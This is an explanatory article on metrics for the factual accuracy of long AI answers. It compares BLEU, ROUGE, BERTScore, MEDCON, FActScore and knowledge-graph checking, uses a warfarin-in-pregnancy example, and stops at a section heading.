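# Measuring the factual accuracy of long AI answers: knowledge-graph checking compared with BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, MEDCON and FActScore

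## What a factuality score compares an answer with

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions with a paragraph or more of text. These long-form answers make many statements, and a few can be false even when the text around them is correct and reads well. A factuality score estimates how much of an answer is true. Researchers use these scores to compare models, and developers can use them to withhold answers that seem unreliable.

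Every automatic factuality score compares an answer with an existing source, because no program can check a sentence against the world directly. The source can be an answer that a person wrote, a body of text such as Wikipedia, or a database of facts, and this choice largely determines which errors the score can detect. The most direct comparison of the three approaches so far is a medical study, *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tested a database-backed score called FAITH against scores of the other two kinds.

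### Why long answers are hard to score

A long answer is harder to mark than a short answer to a question with one accepted solution, because it contains many claims that can each be right or wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people split biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT into separate pieces of information. The average biography had about eight sentences and 35 pieces of information. About 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not, so a grader could not accurately mark those sentences as simply true or false.

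A factuality score can change a great deal depending on whether it counts claims or whole answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program looks up documents and passes them to the model before it answers. In one category of legal question, 1.6% of the claims made by a system that paired keyword search with GPT-5 were unsupported, but 22.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Most of the faulty answers in the study had exactly one, although another GPT-5 system occasionally produced an answer with eight or more. The percentage of faulty answers matters to someone who intends to file a whole answer in court, while the percentage of unsupported claims may be more useful for comparing two models.

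Good answers to the same question can also differ in content, not just wording. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient. Two answers can list entirely different dishes and be equally good. A grader who treats one list as the only correct answer will wrongly mark down the other.

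A *reference* is a human-written answer with which a generated answer is compared. Zhou and colleagues note that references are rarely available in practice. The alternative, checking answers by hand, takes time and money. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography checked. In a 2026 study of answers about research papers, two postgraduates needed around ten hours to check some 120 claims, and they still disagreed on 7.5% of the judgements about whether a paper supported a claim. Such disagreement matters because expert judgement is the standard against which researchers test automatic scores.

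### How often current models make errors

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with another model asking two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite a source for their factual claims. An automatic judge then searched the web, opened the cited sources in full where it could, and checked whether they supported the claims. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average failure rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. On medical guidelines alone, its failure rate was 29.2% with search and 85.6% without.

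These rates include true statements with the wrong citation. The judge counted a claim as a failure if the cited source did not exist or did not match, or if the source was real but did not contain what the model attributed to it. Models seldom cite anything when programming, so there the judge looked for invented packages and functions and counted whole responses. Non-existent or wrong sources were the less common problem. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with search failed on the source itself in 7.0% of claims and on the content in 29.5%. In one example, a model claimed that a well-known test set covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited a real paper for it, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

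Fan and colleagues also deliberately wrote hard questions, many of them about things that few documents mention. On LongFact, an older set of prompts about well-documented topics, they report that models of the GPT-5 family had an error rate of around 1% without web access. Models of roughly the same generation can thus have error rates of 1% or well over 50%, depending on the questions and on what counts as an error. The models in *HalluHard* date from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI picked those conversations because they tend to provoke errors, so they are a fair test of improvement but don't reliably show how often ordinary users meet a false statement.

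### What factuality is, and what it is not

Factuality concerns whether the statements in a text are true of the world. People often use the word "hallucination" for at least two kinds of error, and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) separates them into factuality errors and faithfulness errors. A factuality error can contradict a known fact, as when an answer says that 19 countries use the euro and the annotators have 20. It can also be an invention, as when an answer lists the nonexistent "chromoflare device" among the great inventions of the twentieth century. A faithfulness error departs from a document that the user supplied, such as a news report that the model was asked to summarise.

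The two come apart in both directions. A model that accurately summarises a mistaken leaflet is faithful and wrong. A model that silently corrects the leaflet is right and unfaithful. Fan and colleagues add that faithfulness to a supplied document depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions, since it has to keep to the document and ignore everything else it has learned. They doubt that tests of this kind cleanly measure a model's tendency to make things up. (FAITH, in spite of its name, measures factuality.)

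A statement can be true and still have nothing to do with the question. Min and colleagues often found such statements in biographies written by Perplexity, a chatbot built around a search engine, which copied in search results even when they had little to do with the person. Their annotators labelled these statements irrelevant and did not check them against Wikipedia. The published scores still count them in the total, so a true but irrelevant statement lowers the score as much as an unsupported one.

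Completeness is the property hardest to separate from factuality. *Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that the chosen source supports. *Factual recall* is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the answer does contain. An answer of one safe, true sentence has perfect precision but may be useless. Min and colleagues say that their score measures only precision and that a model can raise it by writing less. Current models do less well on recall. On a test of completeness by Chen and colleagues, the best of 14 models scored 58.7%. The test deducts more for contradicting a required fact than for omitting it, which seems right for a test of reliability, but it means the remaining 41.3% is not an error rate.

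### Claims, triples and verdicts

Most recent scores first split the answer into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The sentence "Warfarin, which patients take by mouth, is safe in pregnancy" contains two claims about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. It is true that patients take it by mouth, but false that it is safe in pregnancy. A score that checks each claim separately can credit the first and reject the second.

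A program can store a simple claim as a *triple*, written (subject, relation, object). Zhou and colleagues give the example (Barack Obama, was born in, Hawaii). A *knowledge graph* is a large collection of such triples, where each entity is a node and each relation is a labelled line, or edge, between two nodes. Their study uses the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) as its medical graph, which merges over 200 medical vocabularies and records more than 23 million relationships among 3.4 million concepts.

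Two entities without an edge between them may still have a connection through others. A *path* is a chain of triples that leads from one entity to another:

(*e*₁, *r*₁, *e*₂, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

Here each *e* is an entity and each *r* is the relation between the entities on either side of it, so a path through *k* entities has a length of *k* − 1 relations. For instance, a graph might record that warfarin inhibits an enzyme and that this enzyme recycles vitamin K. Those two triples form a path of length two from warfarin to vitamin K, and the path is evidence for a claim that the graph does not store explicitly.

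The claims in an answer are checked against a *knowledge source*, such as Wikipedia, search results, clinical guidelines or a graph. The source may support a claim, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the claim is *unverifiable*. A source's *coverage* is the share of claims it either supports or contradicts.

Unverifiable claims cause much of the disagreement between scores, because the same claim can lower an answer's score under one method and have no effect under another. A claim may be missing from every reliable source because it is invented, or because it is an obscure truth that nobody has recorded there. The invented chromoflare device belongs to a category that *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* defines partly by the impossibility of verifying the claim, so that scheme counts missing evidence as an error. Min and colleagues reach a similar result by labelling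 every relevant claim either "supported" or "not supported". One of their unsupported claims is that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Nothing on Wikipedia contradicts it, but her page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her, and the annotators took both omissions as evidence against the claim. Zhou and colleagues instead label a claim unverifiable and drop it from the score if it mentions something that they cannot find in the graph.

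A factuality score is meant to measure whether an answer is true, but it can only measure agreement with a source, and no method closes this gap entirely. Min and colleagues accept this and define their score relative to a source that users consider trustworthy, because reputable sources sometimes conflict. This is sensible, but it makes a factuality score hard to interpret without the name of its knowledge source.

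### A test case: warfarin in pregnancy

A small example makes the differences between scores easier to see. Suppose that someone asks whether a pregnant woman can take warfarin. An expert has written this reference:

> Warfarin is contraindicated in pregnancy.

"Contraindicated" means that doctors should not give the drug in that situation; "indicated" means that it is a recommended treatment. (Prescribing information makes an exception for some women with mechanical heart valves, which the example leaves aside.) Three models reply:

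- Answer A: "Pregnant women should not take warfarin."
- Answer B: "Warfarin is indicated in pregnancy."
- Answer C: "Warfarin is contraindicated in pregnancy. It blocks vitamin K recycling."

Answer A is true and restates the reference in other words. Answer B is nearly a copy of the reference, but it is false and dangerous. Answer C repeats the reference and adds a true fact about how the drug works.

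A factuality score should put A and C well above B. It should not favour either A or C, since everything in both is true. Someone who also values completeness might prefer C, if a good answer ought to mention the mechanism, and someone who wants a short reply might prefer A, but these preferences are not about truth. A score that places C below A because of the added sentence penalises a true statement, and a score that places B above A fails at its main task.

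### Three kinds of comparison

The oldest approach is to compare the answer with a reference. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that two texts share, BERTScore compares numerical representations of their meaning, and the medical score MEDCON compares the medical concepts they mention. All four need a reference for every question and measure how closely the answer resembles it. An answer that closely follows a correct text will usually be correct, but in the warfarin case the wrong answer, B, differs from the reference by a single prefix, while the right answer, A, shares hardly a word with it apart from the drug's name. According to Zhou and colleagues, this reliance on resemblance is probably why several studies have found that such scores agree poorly with clinicians, who attend to whether specific claims are right.

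A different approach uses text as evidence. The evaluator splits the answer into claims, finds passages relevant to each one, and decides whether they support it. FActScore does this with Wikipedia, and the judge in *HalluHard* does it with web pages and papers. Nobody has to write a reference, and the wording of the answer matters much less. For example, a guideline against using warfarin in pregnancy supports both Answer A and the first sentence of Answer C, and it contradicts Answer B. But someone or something has to read the passage and recognize this. In automatic versions the reader is generally another language model, called an *LLM judge*, which can misread the passage or rely on what it learned in training instead. The result also depends on whether the search found the right passage.

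The knowledge-graph approach, which FAITH represents, replaces the passages with triples. The evaluator turns each claim into a triple, finds the nodes for its subject and object (a step called *entity matching*), and examines the path between them. Answer B's wording differs from the truth by only one prefix, but in the graph "indication" and "contraindication" are separate relations with separate labels. Zhou and colleagues use this pair to explain why a score must consider the meaning of the edges as well as their number. The drawback is that every claim has to fit the form of the graph. A program must recognise that "pregnant women" in Answer A belongs with the node for pregnancy, and that "should not take" expresses a contraindication. For Answer C, the graph also needs some connection between warfarin and vitamin K. If it has none, a true sentence has no support, and the designer of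 the score has to decide whether to ignore the sentence or count it against the answer.

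## Similarity to a reference text: BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore were designed as quick ways to compare systems that translate, summarise or caption, and none of the three original papers presents its score as a measure of factual accuracy. Researchers have since applied the scores to long answers and clinical notes, where a single false word can matter more than clumsy phrasing.

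### BLEU: phrases shared with a translation

Around 2000, developers of translation software changed their systems daily, but human evaluation of the results could take weeks or months. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed a faster, cheaper substitute. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and they measured closeness by counting the *n-grams* they shared, or runs of *n* consecutive words ("is contraindicated in" is a 3-gram).

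BLEU starts from precision, here the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision is easy to fool. If a program translates a sentence as "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", all seven words occur in the reference and precision is perfect. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that a word earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this one, which gives a precision of 2/7. For a whole test set, the program adds up the clipped matches and divides once:

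*p*ₙ = (clipped n-gram matches in all generated texts) / (n-grams in all generated texts)

BLEU calculates precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words. Single-word matches mainly show whether the translation has the right content, and longer matches show whether it is fluent. Precision drops steeply as the runs get longer, so Papineni and colleagues combined the four precisions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fourth root.

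Very short texts can still get high precision. The two-word translation "of the" matches one of the paper's references perfectly. Recall would normally correct for this, but it works badly with several references, since a good translation chooses one of the possible wordings and does not include them all. BLEU has a *brevity penalty* instead:

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* ≤ *r*

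Here *c* is the total length of the generated texts and *r* is the total length of the references, taking for each text the reference closest to it in length. For "of the" and a 16-word reference, the penalty multiplies the score by e⁻⁷, or about 0.0009. The full formula is:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, although many papers multiply it by 100.

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese news translated into English by two people and three machines. The scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers and at 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. These correlations are high, but they rest on only five translators, and the people were far better than the machines, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. The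 better human translator scored only 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four, for the same translations.

The paper warns that BLEU only has to agree with human judgement on average over a test set, and that its scores for individual sentences will often be wrong. A translation containing "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference has "economy of East Asia". Such errors cancel out when someone compares two systems over hundreds of sentences, but not when someone checks whether one particular answer is right.

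### ROUGE: how much of the reference is there

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, adapted the idea to summaries. Here too the motive was cost, since even a simple manual evaluation for one summarisation conference would have taken over 3,000 hours. BLEU divides by the length of the generated text, but ROUGE-N divides by the length of the reference, which makes it a measure of recall:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the generated text) / (n-grams in the reference)

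ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of consecutive words. Many later papers also compute precision (*P*) and report its harmonic mean with recall (*R*), F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high.

ROUGE-L drops the fixed phrase length. It looks for the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of *m* words and a generated text of *n* words:

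*R* = LCS / *m*, *P* = LCS / *n*

Lin combines these into an F-measure with an adjustable weight. Equal weights give the ordinary F1, but the summarisation conference set the weight so high that only recall counted. For texts with several sentences, the program compares each reference sentence with every generated sentence and counts every word matched in at least one comparison.

Lin's example shows both the advantage of ROUGE-L and its limits. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two sentences compared with it are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each shares one pair of adjacent words with the reference, so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L scores the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, because the second has the words in the wrong order. The second still gets half the maximum score, even though it reverses who killed whom.

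ROUGE-L correlated with human judgements at 0.99 on one set of 100-word single-document summaries, but at only about 0.5 on two sets of multi-document summaries. The judges estimated how much of a human summary's content each machine summary contained. Adding a false sentence to a summary that covered everything would not have lowered the judges' score, so even the 0.99 correlation is evidence about coverage, not accuracy.

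These scores are best at measuring coverage. Suppose the expert's reference about warfarin were the two sentences of Answer C, and a model replied with only the first. All of the model's words would match, but ROUGE-1 recall would be 0.5 because half of the reference is missing. The brevity penalty alone would reduce BLEU to 0.37. If the reference contains everything a good answer needs, low recall is a useful sign that something is missing. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) found that, on one set of clinical notes, the recall versions of ROUGE tracked factual recall better than any other score tested.

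BLEU and ROUGE also take very little computation, and they give the same score every time for the same texts and settings. However, *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) points out that "BLEU score" covers several variants with different parameters and implementations, whose results are not comparable. A BLEU score reported without these details is hard to reproduce.

### The warfarin answers, scored by hand

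The warfarin example is short enough to score by hand. The reference is "Warfarin is contraindicated in pregnancy", and the calculation ignores capitals and punctuation.

Answer B, "Warfarin is indicated in pregnancy", has five words, and four of them are in the reference. Precision and recall are both 4/5, so ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.80. Answer C contains all five words of the reference but has ten words, so its recall is 1, its precision is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.67. Answer A, "Pregnant women should not take warfarin", shares only the drug's name with the reference. Its precision is 1/6, its recall is 1/5 and its F1 is 0.18.

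BLEU can be limited to single words and pairs of words. In that version, Answer B matches 4 of its 5 words and 2 of its 4 pairs, so its score is the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.63. Answer C matches 5 of its 10 words and 4 of its 9 pairs, so it scores 0.47. Answer A matches no pairs, so it scores zero. The brevity penalty is 1 for every answer because none is shorter than the reference.

| Score | A (true, reworded) | B (false) | C (true, with an added fact) |
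|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| BLEU, words and pairs | 0 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

No row puts both true answers above the false one. Answer A never scores higher than B, and the order of B and C depends on the variant. C scores higher than B on ROUGE-1 recall but lower on F1, because C's second sentence matches nothing in the reference and lowers its precision. Replacing that true sentence, "It blocks vitamin K recycling", with the false "It cures morning sickness quickly" would not change any figure in C's column.

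BLEU-4, the standard version, does give the false answer a zero, but only because the sentence is so short. The changed word is in the middle of five, so no run of three words matches the reference, and one zero among the four precisions makes their product zero. Papineni and colleagues expected such zeros to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. Many programs also smooth single-sentence scores by replacing zero counts with small values, which would put B above A again.

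A one-word error that reverses the meaning is as dangerous in a long answer as in a short one, but it barely lowers the long answer's score. Suppose an answer copies a 100-word reference exactly, except that "contraindicated" has become "indicated" in the middle. This changes one word, two word pairs, three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences. If no phrase repeats, BLEU-4 is about 0.97 and ROUGE-1 is 0.99.

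Adding references can raise the scores of true answers in unusual words, but it cannot lower the score of a false answer if the program takes the best match, as Lin's does. If the expert also wrote down Answer A as an acceptable wording, A's score would rise to 1, but B's would stay at 0.80 because its resemblance to the original reference would not change.

Names cause the same two kinds of mistake. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) illustrates them with a question about influential European film directors. A score based on shared words misses Federico Fellini when the answer calls him "Il Maestro". It also wrongly matches Ingmar Bergman when the answer discusses his son.

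### BERTScore: comparing meanings instead of words

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) developed BERTScore to score paraphrases more accurately. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter has the right meaning. They intended BERTScore for generated text in general and tested it on translations and image captions.

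BERTScore uses BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. Tokens with similar uses tend to get similar embeddings. An embedding also depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. BERTScore compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows.

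The calculation has three steps. A program computes embeddings for every token in the reference *x* and the generated text *y*, and scales each one to length 1, so that the cosine is simply the product **x**ᵢ·**y**ⱼ. It then finds the most similar token in the other text for each token. Finally, it averages these best similarities, over the reference's tokens for recall and over the generated text's tokens for precision:

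*R* = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ **x**ᵢ·**y**ⱼ

*P* = (1/|*y*|) Σⱼ maxᵢ **x**ᵢ·**y**ⱼ

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

|*x*| and |*y*| are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. BERTScore uses *greedy* matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if another token has already been paired with it, so there is no equivalent of BLEU's clipping rule.

Two refinements are optional. One gives rare words more weight, using *inverse document frequency*:

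idf(*w*) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain *w*)

A word that occurs in every reference gets a weight of zero, before a small correction for unseen words. Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting helped considerably with image captions but made little consistent difference to translation. It could make the scores less useful in a test set devoted to one drug, because the drug's name would count for almost nothing.

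The other refinement makes the numbers easier to read. Cosines could in theory run from −1 to 1, but in practice BERTScore values fall in a much narrower range. Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences to find the average score *b* of texts that have nothing to do with each other, and then rescaled:

rescaled *R* = (*R* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Rescaling with a baseline of 0.80, for example, turns a raw score of 0.90 into 0.50. This never changes which of two systems scores higher, but a reader who doesn't know whether a paper has rescaled its scores can badly misjudge them. The range of scores also depends on the language model used.

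BERTScore is slower than BLEU but still fast. Zhang and colleagues used it to score 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU. Its scores for individual sentences also correlated better with human judgements. For German-to-English translations, the rank correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for BLEU.

BERTScore should handle Answer A, the true answer, better than BLEU and ROUGE do, because the score no longer depends on a single shared word. "Pregnant" and "pregnancy" are different strings, but their embeddings are likely to be close, and "should not take" may partly match "contraindicated".

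Answer B benefits even more. Four of its five words also appear in the reference, in almost the same context, so their cosines will be near 1. "Indicated" and "contraindicated" are related medical terms that occur in the same kinds of sentence. If, for illustration, the four shared words have a similarity of 0.95 and this pair has 0.80, recall is 0.92. Answer A, which shares only one word with the reference, would need an average above 0.92 to overtake it. Even if the pair's similarity were only 0.50, B would reach 0.86.

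### Tests with negation and opposites

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERTScore detects a reversal of meaning. They used pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", and measured how often a score ranks a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.685, compared with 0.536 for ROUGE-L and 0.527 for BLEU, but it still ranked the pairs wrongly in almost a third of comparisons. A version of BERT trained on such pairs reached 0.831, so part of the weakness seems to come from how BERTScore uses BERT rather than from BERT itself.

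Results for negation are worse. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that Leung and colleagues tested 20 pairs of sentences in which one negated the other, and that BERTScore and a related method rated the pairs as highly similar. It also reports that other researchers damaged texts in various ways and found that scores dropped for most kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negation. BERT may be the cause. When Ettinger removed the category word from sentences that said what something is or is not, BERT filled in the same true category in both cases.

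The closest published parallel to "indicated" and "contraindicated" is research on opposites in machine translation. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), sentences with one critical sentiment error had an average BERTScore of 0.85. Unrelated sentences can also have high raw scores, but nonsense translations in the same test scored far lower. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) attributes the problem to the way models learn a word's embedding from the words around it. Opposites often appear in similar contexts, as in "the food was good" and "the food was bad", so their embeddings are similar.

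In the first of these translation studies, average BERTScores did fall steadily as real translations lost more of the original sentiment, but scores for individual sentences varied so much that a serious error did not reliably produce a low score. Both studies concern sentiment, so applying their results to drug safety is an assumption. But BERTScore gives no special weight to the one token that reverses a sentence's meaning, and in a long answer that token is one among hundreds.

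### What happens with long texts

These scores are also less reliable for long answers, because two texts of several hundred words can overlap heavily without agreeing on anything. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed this with questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which ask for a paragraph of explanation in plain language. They computed ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two kinds of text that could not be good answers: a randomly chosen answer to a different question, and the question itself copied out five times.

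The random answers scored 16.2 and the repeated questions scored 20.0. A retrieval-augmented system of the time, which tried to answer the questions, scored 16.1. On a question about shielding electronics from solar flares, a random answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, while the human-written answer scored 18.6.

ROUGE-L also scored a system's answers above human answers that people preferred. Krishna and colleagues built a system that led the public ranking with a ROUGE-L of 24.4. The longest human answer to each question scored only 21.2 when compared with the other human answers. But when people saw both, 68% of their ratings favoured the human answer and 14% the system's. The annotators said that both were often fluent and similar in style, but that one of them eventually wandered off topic.

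Two features of the test may exaggerate the result. Reddit users can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, which would lower the overlap between human answers. ROUGE-L also tends to rise with length, and the system wrote long answers. Krishna and colleagues also blame open questions, such as what causes traffic, where even an excellent answer may share few words with the reference. The scores for nonsense and for a good human answer were therefore only a few points apart.

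A test on medical notes gave a similar result. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, asked models to write a clinical note from the transcript of a doctor-patient conversation. The conversations were role-played or written by medical experts. For comparison, the researchers included a method that finds the training conversation with the most similar medical concepts and returns that conversation's note unchanged.

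The borrowed notes, which were about other patients, had a ROUGE-L of 40.47, compared with 45.97 for GPT-4 and 48.62 for the best system, a smaller model trained on notes from the same collection. BERTScore was even less useful for detecting the wrong notes. For the physical examination section, the borrowed notes had the highest BERTScore of any method, at 74.63 compared with 71.79 for GPT-4. For the section on the patient's history and complaints, they scored 72.10 and GPT-4 scored 63.34.

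Clinical notes have standard headings and stock phrases, such as "no murmurs", so much of the text in any two notes will match. Yim and colleagues attribute the best system's success partly to its having learned these conventions. The borrowed note came from a similar encounter, so some of its statements may have been true of the new patient by chance. The study does not count how many were, but a doctor still could not safely use the note. The concept-based MEDCON separated the borrowed note from GPT-4's much more clearly, with scores of 33.30 and 57.78 respectively.

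BERTScore is also harder to use on long texts, because the standard BERT model can process at most 512 tokens at a time, and long words often count as several tokens. BLEU and ROUGE have no such limit. Ben Abacha and colleagues found that 31% of the summaries in one large collection of medical notes exceeded it. If a program cuts off the rest of a text, errors after the cut don't affect the score. Yim and colleagues avoided this by calculating BERTScore separately for each of four parts of a note.

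Their remedy was a *sliding window*. The program splits a long text into segments of up to 512 tokens, each overlapping the previous one by 100. A 900-token text needs two segments, covering tokens 1 to 512 and tokens 413 to 900. BERT computes embeddings for each segment separately, and the program joins them into one sequence before looking for the best matches.

The window includes every token in the score, but it doesn't make the comparison stricter. Each token can now match any token in a longer text, and with more candidates the best match can only stay the same or improve. The words in a sentence that tells a patient to stop a drug can closely match those in a reference sentence that tells the patient to start it, or words spread across several sentences. Embeddings capture some of the context that distinguishes the two instructions, but the tests with negation suggest that they often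 don't capture enough.

### Where researchers still use them

All three scores remain common. *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% and BERTScore in 44% of recent summarisation papers at three conferences on language technology. In medicine, *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) reviewed 113 studies, of which 74 used ROUGE, 60 used BLEU and 20 used BERTScore.

Some newer benchmarks limit what they use similarity for. ArchEHR-QA is a yearly competition in which systems answer patients' questions from their health records. According to *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025), a report by one of the teams, the organisers split the score equally between "relevance", which they calculated from BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and three other metrics, and "factuality", which depended on whether an answer cited the sentences of the record that annotators had marked as essential. This division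 is sensible, but citing the right sentence does not guarantee that the answer reports it correctly. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), the 2026 competition kept the same six metrics for answers of up to 75 words and scored the choice of evidence in a separate task.

*MEDRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) makes a similar separation. Its benchmark gives a model a short clinical text that may contain one medical error, and the model has to say whether there is an error, find the sentence containing it and rewrite that sentence. The benchmark scores the first two tasks against exact labels. For the rewritten sentence, it averages ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT, a score produced by a trained model, counting a missed error as zero.

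On the Japanese questions, GPT-5 found the faulty sentence slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4 (83.7% against 82.3%), but its corrections were less similar to the references (an average of 0.577 against 0.620). Iwase and colleagues caution that similarity to a single reference does not show whether a correction is right, sufficient or safe. In one of their cases, an 80-year-old woman with lung cancer tells her doctor that she wants to "end it all", and the doctor replies with a question about physical symptoms. In the reference correction, the doctor acknowledges her distress and invites her to say more. In GPT-5's version, the doctor first checks for suicidal intent and makes sure that she is safe. A clinician could defend that response, but it can score lower because the safety check is not in the reference.

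## Overlap of medical concepts: MEDCON and related metrics

MEDCON, which Yim and colleagues introduced with ACI-BENCH, compares only the medical concepts that two texts mention, whereas BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore compare all the words in a clinical note, including its headings and stock phrases. MEDCON uses UMLS to recognise the concepts, but it does not check whether statements about them are true.

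### How MEDCON works

In UMLS, a *concept* is a unit of meaning. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) notes that a single concept routinely groups dozens of synonyms from different vocabularies. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same concept, so MEDCON counts them as a match, although ROUGE finds no words in common.

MEDCON first runs QuickUMLS, a program that Soldaini and Goharian presented in 2016, on both the generated text and the reference. QuickUMLS looks for phrases spelled like names in UMLS. According to the medspacy documentation, it considers phrases of up to five tokens and by default accepts a name if the similarity is at least 0.7. The default measure is Jaccard similarity, which here is the number of three-letter runs that two strings share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both. The misspelling "diarrrhea" has seven such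 runs, including all six in the correct spelling, so the similarity is 6/7, or about 0.86, and QuickUMLS still finds the concept.

The second step filters concepts by category. UMLS assigns every concept to one or more broad categories, called semantic types, and the National Library of Medicine's *UMLS Semantic Network* sorts these types into still broader *semantic groups*. AgroPortal, a website that hosts vocabularies, lists 15 groups, of which MEDCON keeps seven: anatomy, chemicals and drugs, devices, disorders, genes and molecular sequences, phenomena, and physiology. This removes many concepts with little clinical content, such as places and organisations, but it also removes procedures, which include operations and diagnostic tests. Inventing an operation may therefore not lower a note's score, unless the operation's name includes a term from one of the seven groups, such as a body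 part.

The last step calculates precision, recall and F1 as for ROUGE, but with sets of concepts in place of words. If *G* is the set from the generated text and *R* is the set from the reference, the F1 is:

MEDCON = 2|*G* ∩ *R*| / (|*G*| + |*R*|)

The vertical bars stand for the number of concepts in a set, and *G* ∩ *R* contains the concepts that occur in both *G* and *R*. Each concept counts once, no matter how often it appears in a text.

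A MEDCON score depends on how well the program recognises concepts, which is still difficult. *UMCR* (2026) presents a newer recogniser that uses language models. It had the best average performance in the paper's tests, yet its F1 for finding and identifying concepts was only 0.51. That figure covers several datasets and vocabularies and does not measure QuickUMLS itself. Some errors cancel out in MEDCON, because a program that misidentifies a phrase in the reference will probably misidentify the same phrase in the answer. Recognition errors matter more when the answer uses different words from the reference, which is when a concept-based score should have an advantage.

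### Clinical content and the format of a note

Different systems scored highest on MEDCON and ROUGE in ACI-BENCH. GPT-4 had the highest MEDCON score, 57.78 out of 100, while the smaller model that led on ROUGE scored 48.23 on MEDCON. Yim and colleagues explain that GPT-4 captured many relevant clinical facts but had not learned the collection's usual format.

The scores for individual sections fit this explanation. BERTScore had scored another patient's note higher than GPT-4's for both the physical examination and the patient's history. MEDCON reversed both results, giving GPT-4 42.59 against 24.63 on the examination and 44.25 against 23.04 on the history. Because MEDCON counts only medical concepts, standard phrases raise the score of the wrong patient's note less.

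However, a text can get a high MEDCON score without being a clinical note. Yim and colleagues scored the complete transcript of each conversation as if it were the note. The transcripts scored 55.65 on MEDCON, only about two points below GPT-4 and well above the model that led on ROUGE, but they scored only 30.61 on ROUGE-L. On average, a transcript was more than twice as long as the reference note, but MEDCON does not penalise repetition, and most of the concepts in a note come up somewhere in the conversation.

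This result makes some sense, since a transcript accurately records what people said. But it also includes the doctor's questions about symptoms the patient turns out not to have. MEDCON scores a question about chest pain the same as a finding of chest pain, so a high score is better evidence that a text covers the right topics than that it reports them correctly.

### A vocabulary, not a body of evidence

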